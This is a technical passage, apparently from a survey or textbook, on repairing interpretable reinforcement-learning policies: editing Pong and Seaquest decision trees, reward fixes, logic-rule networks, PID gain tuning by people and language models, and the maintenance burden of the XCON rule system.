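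A suspicious test in a tree does not prove that the policy depends on it, so someone has to run the policy in a game where the enemy does not always follow the ball. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe how they built such a game, a variant of Pong called LazyEnemy. Pong's source code is proprietary, so they alter the console's memory while the game runs. One memory cell controls the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever that value is positive, the ball is travelling towards the right-hand paddle, and their code overwrites the enemy's height with its previous value. The enemy freezes after each return and moves again only when the ball comes back.

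LazyEnemy is a good test because it should be no harder than the original game. A policy that fails in it probably relied on something that the change removed, whereas a policy that fails in a harder game may just lack the skill. Blüml and colleagues checked with about 130 people that such variants are easy to adapt to. In 13 of 15 games, people who had practised only the original did better in the variant. The most robust neural agent, IMPALA, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. SCoBots with decision trees lost less than 30 percent in nine games but did worse in the others, so readable policies rely on shortcuts too.

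The printed program first goes wrong in a fairly small set of states. It uses the enemy's height only when x is at most 0.05, which is presumably about the left half of the court. In LazyEnemy, that height is out of date only while the ball is moving right. The wrong moves therefore come early in the ball's approach. After that, the program uses the ball's position again, but the paddle may be too far away to reach the ball.

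Kohler and colleagues repaired the program by replacing Enemy.y with Ball.y in that one test. The edited program did as well as before in the original game and no longer lost performance in LazyEnemy. Both results are to be expected. In the original game, the two heights rarely lie on opposite sides of 0.25, so the edit rarely changes the test's result. If the heights followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 99.6 percent, this would happen about 3 percent of the time. It happens much more often in LazyEnemy. Evaluating the program only in the original game therefore could not have shown whether the repair worked.

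Two features of this case made the repair easier. First, the threshold could stay at 0.25, presumably because the rescaling puts both heights on a similar scale. High correlation alone would not be enough, since heights in metres and feet correlate perfectly but need different thresholds. Second, the editor did not need to understand what the rule is for. When the enemy is high on the screen, and the ball with it, the rule moves the paddle down, which looks backwards. Perhaps this keeps the paddle near the middle while the ball is far away. The substitution preserves this behaviour and changes only which object's height the rule uses. A person who also swapped "up" and "down" because they looked wrong would have made a second, much riskier edit.

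### Hiding the enemy and retraining

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the same fault without editing the tree. They removed the enemy from the list of objects and trained new agents for 20 million frames, which took 5 hours and 42 minutes for Pong. The new agents averaged 17.5 points out of a possible 21, against 17.2 for agents that could see the enemy. They also coped with a variant called NoEnemy, in which the enemy plays as usual but is invisible. The original SCoBots and the neural agents had dropped to the level of random play in this variant. A player can win at Pong without seeing the enemy by returning steep shots that are hard to catch.

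The one-line edit takes much less work than retraining and leaves every other rule unchanged. Retraining may change all the rules, so whoever checked the old policy has to check the new one from scratch. But retraining can find a strategy that suits the reduced information, whereas the edited program keeps thresholds that CART set when information about the enemy was available.

Hiding the enemy also guarantees that no rule depends on it. In the small Pong program, anyone can confirm the same thing after the edit by searching the text for the enemy. A long tree would need more work. If it used the enemy's height in fifty tests, someone would have to decide for each one whether to substitute the ball's height, and some tests might use the enemy's position for a good reason, such as aiming away from it. At some point it becomes easier to remove the input and retrain, even though this discards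 the good uses along with the bad.

### Seaquest: a missing rule

In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine, shoots sharks and enemy submarines, and picks up divers. According to the manual, the goal is to retrieve as many divers as possible, but Kohler and colleagues report that the game rewards kills, not rescues. Both the neural oracle and the tree that imitated it therefore collected divers but failed to bring them back to the surface. Kohler and colleagues noticed the problem when they listed the features that mattered most to the policy and found that the actual goal was not among them, and they confirmed it by watching the policy play.

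There is no faulty test to replace here, because what the program lacks is a rule. Kohler and colleagues added one at the top:

`if diver_0.x > 0: return "UP"`

The rule makes sense if diver_0 is a diver already on board and its position is zero when there is none, because the condition then means "someone is on board". The name alone doesn't make this clear, since other tests in the program use Diver_1, with a capital letter, apparently for a diver in the water. With the new line, the submarine saved at least one diver in 98.5 percent of episodes, up from 18.6 percent.

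That large effect from one line is good evidence that the rule works as intended, but weaker evidence that the policy now plays well. An episode counts as a success after one rescue, even if the submarine is destroyed a second later, and rescuing ten divers counts no more than rescuing one.

The position of the new line is risky because Python stops at the first "return", so nothing below it runs while a diver is on board. The rest of the program contains 13 lines that return an action, and 11 of them include firing. Most of the tests that lead to them compare positions with those of sharks. With a diver on board, the submarine therefore goes straight up without shooting or taking account of sharks. This may lower the score, which the success rate does not include. Returning "UPFIRE" instead, an action the program already uses elsewhere, would let the submarine shoot on the way up, though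 it would still not avoid anything in its path. A more careful edit would put the new line below a test for nearby sharks, but rescues would then depend on that test being right.

The rule also sends the submarine up as soon as the first diver is on board, so it usually carries only one per trip. If the game fills the diver slots in order, testing diver_3 instead of diver_0 would make the submarine wait for a fourth diver. This might bring more divers to the surface overall, but the submarine would also sink more often before its first rescue. The edited policy could therefore score worse on the share of episodes with at least one rescue, even if it rescued more divers in total.

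Oxygen further complicates the comparison. The printed program does not test the oxygen level, but surfacing refills the tank. The edit makes the submarine surface more often, which also replenishes its oxygen, and longer episodes give it more chances to save divers. It can still run out of oxygen if no diver is around. Comparing the number of divers per episode, the score, the episode length and the causes of death before and after the edit would help separate these effects.

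### Correcting the reward instead

Delfosse and colleagues fixed a similar fault in another game, Kangaroo, by changing the reward. The goal is to get a mother kangaroo up to her captive joey, but punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more points. The researchers added a reward for moving up, and for moving left on even-numbered platforms and right on odd-numbered ones. They then trained new agents, which completed the level. But whoever writes this reward must already know the route, and could write it as rules with little extra effort.

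In Skiing, where the player has to pass between pairs of flags, the researchers first added a reward based on the distance to the next two flags, but the agent learned to stop between them. It skied down the slope only after they added a second term for speed. The score then improved from about −23,000 to −6,530, compared with −4,336 for a human. An extra reward can fail in ways that nobody sees until training has finished, whereas the immediate effect of a new rule is visible in the code. A reward is the better choice when a person can recognise good behaviour but cannot specify the actions that produce it.

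### Tennis: two programs and one test

The Tennis repair differs because the policy was pursuing the right goal but played badly. No INTERPRETER program with 16 to 64 nodes could match the oracle. Kohler and colleagues noticed that the oracle uses one strategy above the net and another below it. They extracted a 32-node program for each side and wrote one test, player_y − enemy_y > 0, to choose between them. The combination did better than a single program of 32 or 64 nodes.

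INTERPRETER already offers the difference between the two players' heights as a feature, so a 64-node tree could have started with the test that the person supplied. It probably didn't because CART judges each test only by its immediate gain. Suppose that "left" is the correct move only when the player is above the net and the ball comes from the left, or when the player is below the net and the ball comes from the right. If all four combinations are equally common, splitting by the player's side leaves "left" correct in half of the cases on each side, the same as before. The split brings no immediate gain, so CART chooses another test, even though this split would make the next test perfect. Kohler and colleagues list this greedy choice among the limitations of their method. Extracting each program separately also gave each its own training data, which may explain part of the improvement.

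The join is safer than the one in the braking patch, because the net separates the players and the test's result cannot change during a rally. Each program also runs on only one side, so an edit to one cannot alter the other's actions. Unlike the Pong and Seaquest repairs, this one needed the oracle, because it required two new programs.

### Editing logic rules and loading them back

A decision tree always gives exactly one action because a state can reach only one leaf. Editing separate logic rules, such as "toggle if A and not B" and "go forward if C", can leave a state with two actions or with none.

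Baugh and colleagues ran into this when they edited the rules of Neural DNF-MT, the network that a program can rewrite as logic. They used Door Corridor, a small grid world in which the agent sees the nine cells in front of it. The agent can turn left, turn right, go forward or toggle, and it has to open three doors to reach a goal. They then created two versions with different endings, one where the agent must stop in front of the goal and toggle it, and one where it must stand on the goal and toggle. An ordinary neural network trained on the original task failed in both versions.

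In the rules for the first version, "forward" requires a_2 to be true and a_1 to be false, while one of the two "toggle" rules requires a_1 to be true. The term a_1 presumably indicates that the goal is straight ahead. If a person had added only the new toggle rule, the agent could have received two commands at once. Likewise, in the rules for the second version, "turn right" requires a_11 to be true, while the new "toggle" rule requires a_11 to be false. With these edits, the agent finished both versions in the fewest possible steps.

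Baugh and colleagues then loaded the edited rules back into the network, which also finished in the minimum number of steps. The conversion is exact. With weights of 6, −6 and 0, if m conditions of a rule fail, the sum at its AND node is

6(1 − 2m).

This is 6 when every condition holds and −6 or lower otherwise, so the node is on exactly when the rule applies. The network is useful because it runs much faster than a logic engine and can handle many copies of a game in parallel.

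The conversion covers the rules but not the encoder network that turns the grid into terms like a_1. Baugh and colleagues could reuse the encoder because the new versions changed how the goal works, not what the agent sees. A new kind of object could have required a term the encoder doesn't produce, and editing the rules would not have added it.

### What rounding to rules loses

An edit to the rules starts from the rounded policy, which may already be worse than the network it came from. This was rarely a problem in Door Corridor, but rounding did more harm in other tasks. In Blackjack, when actions were chosen at random according to each policy's probabilities, the networks won 42.17 percent of games and the extracted rules won 40.79 percent. The preferred action differed from that of a reference policy in about 21 percent of states for the networks and 28 percent for the rules. In a taxi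 game, the processed networks failed to finish within 200 steps from an average of 3.3 of the 300 possible starting positions, even when they always took the most likely action.

Baugh and colleagues made their edits only in Door Corridor, where rounding nearly always worked. Blackjack and the taxi game also use rules with probabilities attached, and only rules without them convert back exactly. So no one has yet demonstrated an edit to a policy that had lost performance in rounding. Someone editing such a policy might be correcting a fault that the original network never had.

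In a follow-up study, *Disentangling Neural Disjunctive Normal Form Models*, Baugh, Perreault and colleagues (2025) trace some of the loss to nodes that cannot become a single rule. They give the example of an AND node with weights of −6, −2, −2, 2 and −6 on inputs a1 to a5, and therefore a bias of −12. If all five conditions (not a1, not a2, not a3, a4, not a5) hold, the sum is 18 − 12 = 6 and the node is on. If one condition with a small weight fails, the sum drops by 4 to 2 and the node stays on. If two of them fail, the sum drops to −2 and the node is off. It is also off if either condition with a weight of −6 fails. The node is therefore on when a1 and a5 are both false and at least two of the other three conditions hold. Rounding every weight to 6 or −6 makes the node require all five conditions, so it comes on for one combination of inputs instead of four.

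Their remedy is to split the node into three rules, one for each pair of the small conditions, which together match the original node exactly. They tested this on ten classification tasks, using the F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. On a mushroom dataset, rounding lowered F1 by 0.316, while splitting lowered it by only 0.029. Splitting lowered F1 less than rounding did on nine of the ten tasks, and slightly more on the tenth, which predicts types of forest cover (0.043 against 0.036). The method has not yet been tested on a control task, and its running time grows exponentially with the number of inputs to a node.

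Splitting also makes the policy harder to edit, so the most faithful translation is not always the easiest to edit. One node has become three rules, and a person who wants to add an exception has to add it to all three. If they miss one, the old behaviour remains in the states that rule covers.

### Repairing a program and training a network to match

Neural DNF-MT can incorporate edited rules exactly because its nodes have the form of logical rules. In *Towards Mixed Optimization for Reinforcement Learning with Program Synthesis*, Bhupatiraju, Agrawal and Singh (2018) had aimed to do something similar for any network. They proposed a loop of four steps: extract a program from the network, repair the program by hand or with an automatic tool, train a network to imitate the repaired program, and improve that network with ordinary reinforcement learning.

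They tried this on CartPole, where a cart moves left or right to keep a pole upright, and each step without a fall earns one point, up to 200. They started with a bad policy in the form of a VIPER tree and corrected it by hand in two stages. The first correction made the cart move in the direction the pole was leaning. The table shows the average reward at each stage.

| Policy | Tree | Network imitating the tree | After short further training |
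|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired | 9.28 | 10.64 | 38.65 |
| First repair | 104.0 | 66 | 79.03 |
| Second repair | 200.0 | 185 | 176.8 |

Bhupatiraju and colleagues conclude that a repaired start helps, since training from the unrepaired policy took about ten times as long to get close to the best score. This seems right, but the table also shows that training a network to imitate the tree lost over a third of the reward after the first repair. After the second repair, the short further training lowered the score. The best policy in the experiment was the hand-edited tree, which already had a perfect score, so CartPole is too easy to show that imitation and further training are worthwhile. They would be useful in a task where a person can fix the main fault but cannot write a policy that is good enough overall.

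Bhupatiraju and colleagues say that a user can stop after the imitation step once the policy is good enough. For a fault like the one in Seaquest, this may be the only sensible option. The last step trains the policy on the game's reward, which does not favour keeping the rule that saves divers.

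## Repairing formulas and controller gains

Changing a leaf in a decision tree affects only one region of states, but a formula has no such regions. Suppose a policy computes its command as a sum of state features, each multiplied by a coefficient. Raising one coefficient by δ changes the command by δ times that feature in every state where the feature is not zero. Even a one-line formula can therefore be hard to correct for a single situation.

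### Linear feedback and PID control

Take a 1 kg mass that slides without friction, at distance x from its target and with velocity v. A *linear feedback* policy pushes it with the force

u = −k₁x − k₂v.

Here k₁ and k₂ are the gains. The first term pulls the mass towards the target like a spring, and the second resists its motion.

PID controllers, which Verma and colleagues used in their racing sketch, add an integral term, here −k₃ times the sum of x over time. This term helps when something pushes steadily on the mass. In a constant 1 N wind, the two-term policy with k₁ = 4 leaves the mass 0.25 m from the target, where the pull of 4 × 0.25 balances the wind. The integral term keeps growing until that error is gone. But it can also make the mass swing forever unless k₃ is less than k₁k₂, the condition given by the Routh–Hurwitz stability test. With k₁ = 4, k₃ has to stay below 4 if k₂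 is 1 but can go up to 11.2 if k₂ is 2.8, so people can't tell whether one gain is safe without knowing the other two.

According to *GA-Agent* (2026), PID controllers run the vast majority of industrial control loops, and they are hard to tune because the goals of accuracy, speed, low overshoot and moderate control effort conflict. People often tune them by hand. For example, automatic steering systems for tractors typically use PID gains set by trial and error (Oksanen, 2026, *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller*).

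### One mass, two gains

The effect of each gain on the sliding mass follows from Newton's law. For a mass of 1 kg, acceleration equals force, so

x″ + k₂x′ + k₁x = 0.

Physicists write this equation as x″ + 2ζωx′ + ω²x = 0. Matching the terms gives ω = √k₁ and

ζ = k₂ / (2√k₁),

the *damping ratio*. If ζ is below 1, the mass swings past the target. Released from rest at a distance of 1 m, it has the velocity

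v(t) = −(ω/√(1 − ζ²)) · e^(−ζωt) · sin(ω_d t), with ω_d = ω√(1 − ζ²).

It turns around when the velocity is next zero, at t = π/ω_d. Its position is

x(t) = e^(−ζωt) · [cos(ω_d t) + (ζ/√(1 − ζ²)) · sin(ω_d t)].

At the turning point the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so the mass has gone past the target by

overshoot = e^(−πζ/√(1 − ζ²)).

The overshoot depends only on ζ, and both gains affect ζ. The table shows what happens when people adjust them one at a time.

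| k₁ | k₂ | Damping ratio | First reaches target | Overshoot | Initial push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.94 s | 44% | 4 N |
| 4 | 2.8 | 0.70 | 1.64 s | 5% | 4 N |
| 16 | 2.8 | 0.35 | 0.51 s | 31% | 16 N |
| 16 | 5.6 | 0.70 | 0.82 s | 5% | 16 N |

The first edit, in the second row, nearly removes the overshoot but makes the mass slower to arrive. If a colleague then raises k₁ to 16 for speed, most of the overshoot comes back, even though k₂ hasn't changed. Quadrupling k₁ halves ζ, so k₂ has to double to restore it. The swings also die down no faster than before, because their decay rate, ζω = k₂/2, doesn't depend on k₁. The mass reaches the target in a third of the time but takes about as long as before to come to rest.

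### Adding an if-statement

An engineer could try to correct the formula locally, as one would a tree. Suppose the gains stay at their original values of 4 and 1, except that k₂ becomes 2.8 within 0.5 m of the target. The mass reaches that boundary at 1.39 m/s. Just outside it, the policy pushes towards the target with 4 × 0.5 − 1.39 = 0.61 N, but just inside, it pushes away with 2.8 × 1.39 − 2 = 1.9 N. The force instantly changes by 2.5 N, which in a real machine would jolt the motor and its load.

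Apart from the jolt, this patch isn't bad. The overshoot falls to about 10 percent, and the mass reaches the target in 1.14 s, sooner than with k₂ = 2.8 everywhere. The engineer could soften the jump by raising k₂ gradually between 0.6 and 0.4 m. But this adds more constants, and anyone who changes k₁ later will have to recalculate the damping in each zone.

A patch that depends on speed, such as "if the mass approaches faster than 1 m/s, push back with 3 N", does worse. The rule first applies 0.83 m from the target. It slows the mass to just under 1 m/s and stops applying, so the formula speeds the mass up until the rule applies again. This continues until the mass is 0.25 m away, where the formula no longer accelerates it. With 100 updates a second, the force reverses and returns about 15 times in 0.6 seconds, and a faster controller would switch more often. Engineers call this *chattering*,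 and it wears out machinery. The overshoot is still about 31 percent. The braking patch failed at a similar handover between rules.

Some formula policies choose between a few fixed actions instead of setting a force. *ReShap* (2026) prints formulas of this kind for LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft gently. One of them is

0.137 + 3.54x + 6.66y − 3.27vₓ + 37.1v_y − 4.07·tilt − 3.52·spin + 6.20·left + 4.52·right,

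where the last two inputs record whether each leg touches the ground. Changing a coefficient here moves the boundary between actions, so it affects only states near that boundary, but those can lie anywhere in the game. Someone who changes the coefficient of the sideways velocity vₓ to correct drifting near the ground may also change what the craft does high up. To prevent this, they would need a new term, such as vₓ multiplied by a quantity that is close to zero at altitude.

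### How a search finds a formula

Engineers choose the form of a PID controller, whereas *symbolic search* looks for both the form and the numbers. *Deep symbolic regression* (2019) introduced one such method for recovering formulas from data and suggested control policies as a future use. Landajuela, Petersen and colleagues then applied it to control in *Discovering symbolic policies with deep reinforcement learning* (2021).

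Their search uses a neural network to write formulas one symbol at a time. Each symbol is an operator, an input or a constant, and operators come before their operands. For example, the sequence "−, ×, −4, x, v" means −4x − v. The formula is complete when every operator has its operands. A simulator then runs each formula as a policy and adds up the reward, and training makes the network more likely to write formulas like the ones that scored best.

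Landajuela and colleagues use *risk-seeking* training, which learns only from the top few formulas in each batch. Suppose one version of the network produces ten formulas that all score 50, and another produces nine that score 0 and one that scores 90. Ordinary training favours the first because its average is higher, but the second is more useful because the user needs only one formula.

The number of possible formulas grows quickly when a policy has several outputs, such as one force for each joint of a robot. Landajuela and colleagues therefore start from a trained neural policy and replace its outputs with formulas one at a time, which they call anchoring. The search finds a formula for the first joint while the network controls the others, then keeps that formula and moves to the next joint. Across eight benchmark tasks, the resulting policies had a better average rank and a better average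 reward than seven neural methods. However, each later formula is fitted to work with the earlier ones, so a person who repairs the first formula could make the others work less well.

*S-REINFORCE* (2023) argues that this kind of search explores too little because the network commits early to certain formulas, although Landajuela and colleagues had added two techniques to encourage exploration. *S-REINFORCE* uses *genetic programming* instead. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* describes genetic programming as starting with random candidates, scoring them, and forming each new generation by altering the best ones or combining their parts. For instance, it could turn −4x − v into −4x − 2v, or replace v with a piece of another formula.

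Harder tasks tend to need longer formulas. In *Symbolic Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Seaquest and another game needed more complex expressions that included information about more objects. *Multi-action Tangled Program Graphs for Multi-task Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control* (Vacher et al., 2026) summarises earlier experiments on eight simulated robots, in which genetic programming matched or beat neural policies on tasks with up to three outputs but did worse on tasks with more.

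All these searches score a formula by its total reward, so each coefficient is a compromise between many situations. A person who sees a coefficient of 2.8 can't tell which situations it was needed for.

One way round this is for people to edit the structure and let a program retune the numbers. In *Discovering Interpretable Multi-Parameter Control Policies for Evolutionary Algorithms Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), researchers studied a neural policy's choices, wrote a formula by hand, then refined it with a tuning program. The policy adjusts the settings of a search algorithm, not a machine. Both the handwritten and tuned formulas beat all existing baselines, even on very large problems.

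Retuning is practical because such policies have few constants. All but one of the policies that Bosio and colleagues published have fewer than ten. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) recommends *Bayesian optimisation* for problems of this size, which uses the results of past trials to choose the next values to test. In the mass example, the colleague who wanted more speed could raise k₁ to 16 and let the program find a suitable k₂. Retuning protects only what the program's score measures, so overshoot may well return if the score leaves it out.

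### INSIGHT: polynomials with explanations

*End-to-End Neuro-Symbolic Reinforcement Learning with Textual Explanations* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tries to make longer formulas understandable by having a language model explain them. In its system, INSIGHT, one network finds the coordinates of objects on the screen. A second, smaller network uses these to score each action. It uses only sums, products, squares, cubes and constants, so a program can write the network out as polynomials. During training, an ordinary neural policy plays the game and the small network learns to imitate it. On nine Atari games, INSIGHT performed about as well as a purely neural agent. In Pong, it averaged 20.9 points out of 21.

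These polynomials are harder to edit than linear feedback because they multiply coordinates together. If a score contains a term like 0.5·y₁·y₂, the effect of moving one object depends on where the other is. Small edits can also have large effects, because Luo and colleagues multiply the scores by 10 before converting them to probabilities. Adding 0.1 to the coefficient of a single coordinate can multiply the odds of an action by up to e, about 2.7.

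Luo and colleagues generated the explanations by giving GPT-4 the rules of the game, the names of the coordinates and the polynomials. When they simply asked for an explanation, it answered that the policy was complex and nonlinear. They got better answers by having it work through the intermediate quantities, then the action scores, and then write a summary. To explain a single decision, they also supplied the object positions and a measure of how sensitive the chosen action was to each coordinate.

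In Luo and colleagues' Pong example, GPT-4 correctly identified the influential inputs. But it also stated that the policy is less likely to move the paddle up when the paddle is already moving up. Luo and colleagues found this true of one intermediate quantity and hard to determine for another. When explaining one decision, GPT-4 described the ball's motion correctly and the paddle's incorrectly. It also reported that the decision was more sensitive to the opponent's paddle than to the ball, which suggests the policy uses the same shortcut that Delfosse and colleagues found in their tree.

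Kohler and colleagues object that such explanations probably come from the language model's prior knowledge of the game, not from understanding the polynomials. They present this as likely, not as an experimental result, and it is plausible because the prompt names Pong and describes how to play it. But general knowledge of Pong would suggest that the ball matters most, and GPT-4 reported the opposite, so it must have used at least some of the supplied numbers. The mistaken claim about the paddle fits the objection better. A direct test would be to rename the inputs, reverse the sign of an important coefficient, and check whether the explanation changes accordingly.

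Luo and colleagues left quantitative evaluation of the explanations to future work, and they did not test whether a person or a language model could use them to correct a policy. The shortcut would be a good test case. Replacing the opponent's height with the ball's in every term would be easy, but the effect would be harder to predict than for the same swap in the Pong tree, because any difference between the two heights changes a polynomial's scores.

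### Language models that retune gains

Changing gains is a narrower task than editing a formula, and researchers have tested language models on it. *ControlAgent* (2024) describes an early system in which language models propose a controller, a program tests it, and the models use the results in their next proposal. *AgenticControl* (2025) reported a PID tracking error 55 percent lower than that of the automatic tuner in MATLAB, a standard engineering program. Gains proposed from only a description of the machine can be rougher. In an example from *When control meets large language models* (2026), such gains gave a fast response with about 20 percent overshoot.

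*Benchmarking and Reasoning Distillation of Large Language Models for Feedback Controller Design* (Zhou, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models on designing controllers for 132 simulated systems. The models had three attempts, with feedback after each. The success rate ranged from 94.8 percent for GPT-5.5 to 50.0 percent for Qwen3.5. A design passed if it settled within 2 percent of the target by the last second and overshot by no more than 100 percent, so the mass with gains of 16 and 2.8 would pass despite its 31 percent overshoot.

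On the systems with four or more moving parts, Qwen, the weakest model, mostly dealt with oscillation by lowering the gains, which caused its failures. Its median proportional gain was 8, compared with 78 for GPT-5.5, which combined high gains with limits on the output. Almost none of Qwen's controllers became unstable, but 68.3 percent ended too far from the target. The same habit would cause trouble in repairs, because lowering a gain reduces the visible oscillation but weakens the response everywhere else.

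PID control was also the harder of the two types of controller that Zhou and colleagues tested, with an average success rate of 63.0 percent, compared with 80.6 percent for *sliding-mode control*. Sliding-mode control drives the system towards a chosen relation between position and velocity and holds it there, often by rapid switching like that of the speed patch. Zhou and colleagues think the language models did better with it because its equations leave less to trial and error. However, the sliding-mode designs that passed had worse average scores than the PID designs that passed, and the models' sliding-mode controllers often oscillated.

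These are tests of design from scratch. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (Shou, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a test of repair. It began with good PID gains for 200 simulated processes and spoiled them in ten ways. A language model received the faulty gains, measurements of the response, and a short diagnosis such as "insufficient damping". It had up to eight rounds to find gains that made the process settle with less than 15 percent overshoot and less than 1 percent lasting error. DeepSeek-V4-Flash repaired the gains for 75 of the 100 simpler processes and 79 of the 100 more complex ones, and Qwen3.7-Plus did so for 89 and 77. Most successes came in the first or second round.

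One example shows that a model can pass the test without finding the fault. The only fault in the gains was that the proportional gain was too low.

| Controller | Proportional | Integral | Derivative | Overshoot | Accumulated error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 0.913 | 0.066 | 10.776 | 27.6% | 33.1 |
| Reference | 2.133 | 0.066 | 10.776 | 7.7% | 16.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.913 | 0.022 | 10.776 | 1.0% | 29.9 |
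| Qwen3.7-Plus | 1.250 | 0.045 | 10.776 | 9.3% | 23.7 |

DeepSeek left the faulty gain alone and cut the integral gain to a third of its value. That removed the overshoot but left the accumulated error almost as large as before. Because the gains all act on the same response, changing the wrong one can hide the fault. In a decision tree, editing a leaf that the faulty state never reaches would leave the fault visible.

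With the diagnoses, DeepSeek repaired 79 of the more complex processes instead of 62, but only 75 of the simpler ones instead of 86. A much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, repaired just 18 of the more complex processes and 13 of the simpler ones. Most of the gains that worked were copied exactly from the examples in the prompt, and when the model's first answer failed, it repeated the same gains in every later round. Training it on 40,000 simulated cases, followed by reinforcement learning, raised its success rate on the first attempt to 94.0 percent.

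Shou and colleagues tested language models but not people, and they tested changes to gains but not to the structure of a formula. Their simulations check only how well the process reaches a new target, so they would not reveal whether a repaired controller had become worse at resisting disturbances.

*GA-Agent* argues that language models should not propose gains directly, because numerical search is better at finding precise values. Its search chooses the gains by minimising a weighted sum of squared measurements, such as overshoot, settling time and effort. Someone who finds the controller too jumpy can raise the weight on overshoot, and the program adjusts all the gains together. However, *AI Control Scientist* (2026) cites studies in which models such as GPT-4o tuned PID gains directly, refining them step by step, and matched or beat traditional analytical methods.

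## Why large rule sets become hard to change

The Pong program fits on a page, so a person who edits one rule can check it against all the others. Nobody can do that with hundreds of rules. Each rule may still be easy to read, but its effect depends on which rules run before it, which facts they change and which exceptions apply.

### A sensible rule that disables the brakes

Suppose a car approaching an obstacle at speed v follows four rules, and the first one whose condition holds decides the action.

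1. If the gap is under v²/10, brake.
2. If the speed is over the limit, coast.
3. If the gap is over 3v, accelerate.
4. Otherwise, hold the speed.

The car is travelling at 10 m/s, 25 m from the obstacle. It holds its speed until the gap is 10 m and then brakes at full force. Passengers complain, so an engineer adds "if the gap is under 2v, coast" to make the car start slowing at 20 m. The engineer puts the new rule at the top to make sure it runs.

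The car now never brakes below 20 m/s. At those speeds v²/10 is smaller than 2v, so every state that meets the braking rule's condition also meets the new rule's, and the new rule comes first. If the car starts at 25 m/s, it brakes to about 20 m/s and then coasts into the obstacle. The braking rule hasn't changed, so rereading it won't reveal the fault. The new line would have done what the engineer wanted in second place, just below the braking rule, but at the bottom it would never run.

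Some systems apply the most specific rule that matches, regardless of the order in which the rules are written. In such a system, "if the gap is under 2v and the road is wet, coast" overrides the braking rule because it has all of that rule's conditions plus one about the road. Below 20 m/s, the car then never brakes on a wet road, and a test on a dry road would not reveal the problem.

A set of n rules contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs in which one rule might interfere with the other. Five rules make 10 pairs, and 500 make 124,750. Checking pairs is not enough, because two rules can together stop a third from ever running even if neither does so alone. If one rule applies at all speeds up to 15 m/s and another at all speeds above 10 m/s, no rule below them ever runs. To find out whether a rule can run, someone has to look for a state that meets all its conditions and fails at least one condition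 of every earlier rule. With yes-or-no conditions, this is the satisfiability problem, which is NP-complete. Modern solvers can often handle instances too large for a person to work out by reading the list.

Rules also share conditions. If a dozen rules calculate stopping distance as v²/10 and a mechanic fits weaker brakes, someone has to find and update the formula in all twelve. Defining "stopping distance" once and using the name in every rule solves that problem, but then changing the definition to fix one rule also changes the other eleven.

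### XCON: from 250 rules to 6,200

Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer manufacturer, used one large rule set daily for years. The program, first called R1 and later XCON, took a customer's order, added any missing components and worked out how to fit together the 90 or so parts of a typical system. Each step changes the situation that later rules face, so XCON has the same difficulty as a controller, although it isn't one. McDermott's *The Formative Years* describes how he and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built it. The later figures in the table come from Polit's *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, and from *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* by Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987). The pair counts are calculated with the formula above.

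| Date | Rules | Possible pairs |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979, prototype | 250 | 31,125 |
| September 1979 | 750 | 280,875 |
| Mid-1980, after a rewrite | 500 | 124,750 |
| December 1980 | 850 | 360,825 |
| About 1984 | 2,500 | 3.1 million |
| 1987 | 6,200 | 19.2 million |

The pair counts overstate the work, because McDermott grouped the rules by subtask. If the 6,200 rules had been divided into separate groups of 50, only about 152,000 pairs would have shared a group, less than one percent of the total. But all of XCON's rules read and changed the same store of facts about the order, so a rule for one subtask could still affect a rule for another by changing a fact that the second rule tested.

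The prototype could already configure simple orders, and McDermott guessed that it had about half the knowledge it needed, but it turned out to have only a third. Special situations took twice as many rules as the basic task. XCON relied heavily on the preference for specific rules, so people could add a rule for a special case and it would override the general rule without any edit to the general rule. This made rules easy to add, but the same preference caused the wet-road rule to disable the brakes.

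The 1980 rewrite of XCON shows how much clutter had built up in under a year. McDermott's team removed about 100 rules that only tested whether a subtask was finished, and 50 that looked up component data. They removed another 150 by merging duplicates, generalising and simplifying, and added about 50 new ones. The rewrite took four person-months, compared with less than a person-year for the whole first version. McDermott had come to think that a program like this has to grow piecemeal, because experts notice what is missing only when they see the program make a mistake. He thought this kind of growth also makes the rules convoluted and harder for maintainers to understand, and he expected XCON to need at least one more rewrite.

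Still, some large additions went smoothly. When DEC wanted XCON to follow special instructions from particular customers, the team added about 100 rules and left the existing ones almost untouched. The new rules detected when an instruction applied and changed the stored facts to satisfy it, and then the ordinary rules ran as usual. McDermott took this as support for the claim that rule-based programs can grow step by step. He was writing in 1981, when XCON had about 850 rules and the people who had written most of them were still around.

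According to Soloway and colleagues, XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was becoming harder to change. About half its rules changed every year, which is roughly 3,100 rules, or 12 every working day. Many of these changes were probably not repairs, since DEC kept bringing out new components and XCON needed rules for them. A controller for a fixed machine would need fewer changes, but any change can disable something else.

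### What the upkeep cost

For the first year that DEC ran XCON itself, it planned a group of 12 people, including five to maintain and extend the rules. That was more than ten times the labour McDermott's team had spent on bringing the program into use, though some of the 12 collected component data or worked on how other departments would use it. Polit calls maintenance probably the largest cost of an expert system but gives no figure. New maintainers needed about three months to become proficient in the rule language. DEC later set up a training programme for such work, with a fourteen-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

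Part of the work was finding out whether a rule was at fault. Between May and December 1980, plant staff filed problem reports on about 40 percent of orders. McDermott found that the causes were spread fairly evenly over five classes: wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, bad input, and confusion by the person reporting. Only about two in five reports called for a change to the rules, but an engineer had to sort through all the reports to find them. In an earlier formal test, six experts had checked 50 orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix, and managers had expected at least 90 percent of orders to be right soon afterwards. But 50 orders were too few to expose the rare combinations that the rules did not yet cover.

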